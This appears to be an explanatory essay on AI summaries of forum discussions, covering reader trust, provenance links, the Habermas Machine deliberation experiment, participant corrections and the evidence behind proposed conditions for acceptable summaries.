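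People who clicked through from a chatbot were more likely than those who clicked from search or social media to do so because they wanted to verify the news or find out about its source. Wanting more detail was the most common reason on every platform, but fewer chatbot users gave it (51%, compared with 59% for search and 60% for social media).

Trust also differs between users and non-users. In the same survey, 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of people overall. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reported an overall figure of 6% for Britain. Good experiences may have led users to trust chatbots, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to try them. Either way, a forum that surveys only the members who press its summary button would probably overestimate how popular summaries are.

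### Links from a summary to the comments

Software can create provenance links by having the model attach a comment's number to each sentence of the summary as it writes, or by matching sentences to comments afterwards. Exact quotations also help readers find the original comments, because they can search the thread for them. Willison asks for quotations when he has Claude list the themes of a Hacker News discussion, and he was pleased with the result for a thread of 316 comments.

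Links to the original comments make only some mistakes easy to find. If a model invents a shopkeeper, the link will lead to a comment that doesn't mention her. A reader who follows a link can also see that the summary changed "terrifying" to "some safety concerns". But a single link can't support a claim about "most commenters", because the reader would need to see every comment the model counted. And if the summary leaves out the bus driver's story, it has no sentence that could link to it. A link can even seem to confirm an error. On BoingBoing, a link from a misattributed quotation would have led to a comment that contained those words, and only an attentive reader would have noticed that the commenter was quoting someone else.

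How much protection links give depends on how many people see them. Suppose a summary has five links, one of them attached to a false sentence, and that 1% of readers open one link at random. The chance that at least one of n readers opens the link to the false sentence is

1 − (1 − 0.01/5)ⁿ

which is about 18% for 100 readers and 86% for 1,000. That reader must then notice the mistake and report it. On a busy site, a few suspicious people can protect everyone else, but on a town forum the false sentence will probably stay. People may click more often in a forum than on Google, since the comment is on the same page, so these figures are only a rough guide.

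Links could also make readers trust a summary more without making them check it, because a row of links looks like evidence of care. This extra trust may be justified, since links make it easier to catch a writer who says something false. With software, however, the same faulty process can produce both the sentence and its link. A forum could test whether its readers check links by sending some of them, with their consent, a practice summary in which several links lead to the wrong comments. If they trusted it as much as a summary with correct links, their trust would not depend on checking where the links lead.

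The clicking figures give some reason to expect this, since almost no one who sees a link in a search summary opens it. Detailed notes on AI use had the opposite effect on news readers, but those notes drew attention to what might go wrong, which a small numbered link doesn't do. Wording may therefore matter as much as the link. A resident can tell what she will find from a link labelled "Read the driver's account", but not from a superscript 3.

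### The Habermas Machine

The best-known case of people preferring a machine's account of their views is an experiment that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team, published in 2024. They named their system the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about how citizens should reason together. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes the procedure:

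1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts a number of statements that the whole group might support.
3. The system predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and holds a simulated election to choose one.
4. Participants read the chosen statement and can write critiques of it.
5. The system can then revise the statement in response.

The simulated election matters because the draft with the most first choices isn't always the one that most people can accept. Suppose ten residents would rank three statements about Mill Road as follows:

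| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Build the lane as planned | Build it with a safer layout at bus stops | Don't build it |
| 3 | Build it with a safer layout at bus stops | Build the lane as planned | Don't build it |
| 3 | Don't build it | Build it with a safer layout at bus stops | Build the lane as planned |

"Build the lane as planned" has the most first choices, but six of the ten prefer the safer layout to the original plan, and seven prefer it to no lane, so it would win a vote against either alternative. An election that uses the full rankings can select this compromise. The model has to draft it first, which depends on using what the bus driver wrote.

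The experiment involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom in April and May 2023, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). The system used a version of Chinchilla, a language model now several generations old. Participants rated its statements above those of human mediators for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness, and views within groups moved closer together than in discussions without a mediator. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56% preferred the machine's statements, a clear but not overwhelming majority.

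People were also judging group statements, which set out what a group could agree on, rather than summaries, which report what its members said. A participant might happily endorse a tactful statement that left out the sharpest argument in the discussion, even if that argument was her own. The system did work critics' points into its revised statements, so they didn't reflect only the majority's views. Even so, high ratings from participants are better evidence that they found the text acceptable than that it represented them accurately.

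One of the main criticisms draws on Habermas's own work. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes an argument by Volpe (2025) that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason things out for themselves. As Volpe reads him, Habermas thought people need some agreement before they can discuss anything properly, for instance about how to treat each other's arguments, but never held that discussion should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández (2025) adds that the designers' choices of training data, goal and method of combining opinions all contain a view of what public discussion is for. Palomo Hernández and Oleart also object to treating political conflict as a technical problem, which can weaken the organisations that stand between citizens and governments.

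Volpe's objection is strongest where people want different things. Three residents who oppose the lane might rank the safer layout second and still want the council to know that they oppose the lane. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system called Pol.is, which uses people's votes to map where they disagree instead of producing one statement for everyone. A town could publish such a map with the compromise so that the council would see both.

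### Why the people summarised make good checkers

Steps 4 and 5 may be the most useful part of the Habermas Machine for an ordinary forum. The bus driver can check for an omission by looking for her own point in the summary, whereas a stranger would have to read the whole thread. The driver also knows what she meant, so she will notice if "I'm against this layout" has become "opposes cycling provision".

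If 400 people each spent half a minute looking for their own point, they would spend 200 minutes in total. One moderator could read the whole 12,000-word thread in 50 minutes. Having participants check takes more work overall, but it takes little of any one person's time and doesn't require finding a volunteer with an hour to spare.

People already try to correct summaries where no procedure exists for doing so. Discourse posts daily summaries of its support forum. In January 2026, ToddZ (2026) complained in *毎日の概要フィードバック* (Japanese for "Daily summary feedback") that one had greatly exaggerated his contribution to a topic, and asked whether keeping a record of the worst mistakes would help. Hardly anyone else could have caught the error, because the praise sounded plausible.

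One BoingBoing member suggested that a summariser account should post the summaries and revise them when someone replied with a correction. The member also saw that it would be hard to stop people from gaming this system. Someone who dislikes the bicycle lane could "correct" the summary until it exaggerated the opposition. One defence is to let people amend only the parts about their own comments. If the driver asks to add her two collisions, the software can check that her comment mentions them.

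A right to amend also helps only people who come back to use it. *Habermolt* notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and return as a discussion develops, so human attention remains the limit. It proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives. That might work for opinions a person has already explained at length. It would do little for the driver, because her representative could mention Harbour Street only if she had told it what she saw there.

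The Habermas Machine's results don't show how much the chance to object affected how much people liked its statements, because they compare one kind of mediator with another. To isolate the effect of critiques, researchers would have to give two groups the same draft and let only one group respond. People may like a statement more because their comments improved it, or because someone asked for their comments. A town could exploit the second effect by inviting objections to a summary it doesn't intend to change.

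### Which conditions have evidence behind them

People who want summaries to be acceptable commonly propose some combination of seven conditions. The table gives the best kind of support for each.

| Condition | Best support so far | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Long threads | Observation | Forum members ask for summaries of long threads |
| Low stakes | Observation | People report checking answers about health and politics |
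| Opt-in use | Observation | Users hide, mute or switch off summaries they didn't ask for |
| Placement beside the thread | Experiment, but on influence and not acceptance | Order and position change how far a summary sways readers |
| Links to comments | Argument | Links make checking possible, but few readers of search summaries open them |
| A named person responsible | Argument | Experiments on related notices and labels disagree |
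| Participants' right to amend | Argument, with some help from experiment | People liked the Habermas Machine's statements, but no comparison isolates the critiques |

Forum members who defend summaries mention length more often than anything else. The Fedora members wanted help with very long topics, and Chapel's community gave up its button partly because its threads were easy to follow. The evidence is consistent but only observational, because nobody in these cases varied the length of a thread while keeping everything else the same.

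Summaries may also be least complete for long threads. When Discourse launched its one-click feature, a staff member explained that for topics of 60 posts or more, the software first selected the top posts with its "best of" algorithm, to avoid feeding thousands of posts to the model. The bus driver's comment had only two likes, so it might not have reached the model in a thread that long, though it would have in a shorter one. Current models can take in far more text at once, so a forum could now raise or remove such a limit.

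The main evidence for low-stakes use is self-reported. In Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many respondents said they treat AI answers in search as a first pass and verify them, especially about health or politics. The Discourse moderator who read the whole topic when it mattered had the same habit. Xu and colleagues' experiment suggests some caution about such accounts, since short summaries shifted people's attitudes on health topics even though they knew the subject was health.

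Readers also have to judge the stakes before they know what the summary left out. A resident who never takes the bus might think a summary of the Mill Road thread is good enough. If it had mentioned that a cyclist hit a blind passenger, she might have thought the question serious enough to read the comments.

Some forum users want to choose whether they see AI summary features. In *User Interface Preferences*, one person asked Discourse for a personal setting to hide its prompts to summarise, because they were "not buying, now or ever", though they accepted that the organisation running the forum might want the feature. In *Discourse is now showing an "AI summary" button on threads*, a member of the Rust programming language's forum shared a few lines of code that hide the button in a reader's own browser.

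Some organisations have adopted or proposed this opt-in principle. A draft in Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal* would have required every user-facing AI feature to be off until users turned it on, especially if it sent their data elsewhere. The daily summaries on Discourse's support forum have their own category, which *The new #forum-summaries category* describes as muted by default, so members see them only if they subscribe.

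Making summaries opt-in satisfies people who don't want to see them, but not people who object to others reading them. The second group included the Chapel user who could ignore the button and many of the Wikipedia editors who rejected a trial that was optional for readers. A personal setting can't settle a disagreement about what kind of place a forum should be. Asking everyone first, as Chapel did, comes closer, but only a handful of people answered.

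Placement has the strongest experimental evidence, but the experiments measured how summaries affected people, not where people wanted them. In Wang and colleagues' study, summaries swayed people more when they came before the reviews, and in Peters and Ziegele's, a summary directly above the comments didn't seem to replace reading them. Both results are reasons to keep the original text in view and perhaps to put the summary second. A summary at the end of a thread may be the fairest, but a newcomer facing 400 comments wants it at the start. One compromise is the EA Forum's, where the summary is a comment below the post that readers can scroll to or past.

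A named person who has compared a summary with the thread can vouch that it omits nothing important, and can answer the driver when she disagrees. Links and choice can't provide either. This checking may not raise readers' trust, because in the experiments on news articles, notes about human oversight sometimes lowered it. A forum might still want it for accuracy. A moderator could check a summary of the ten comments about Mill Road in a minute or two, but hardly anyone needs a summary of ten comments. With 400 comments, checking would take most of an hour, and the moderator would have to do it again each time the software updated the summary.
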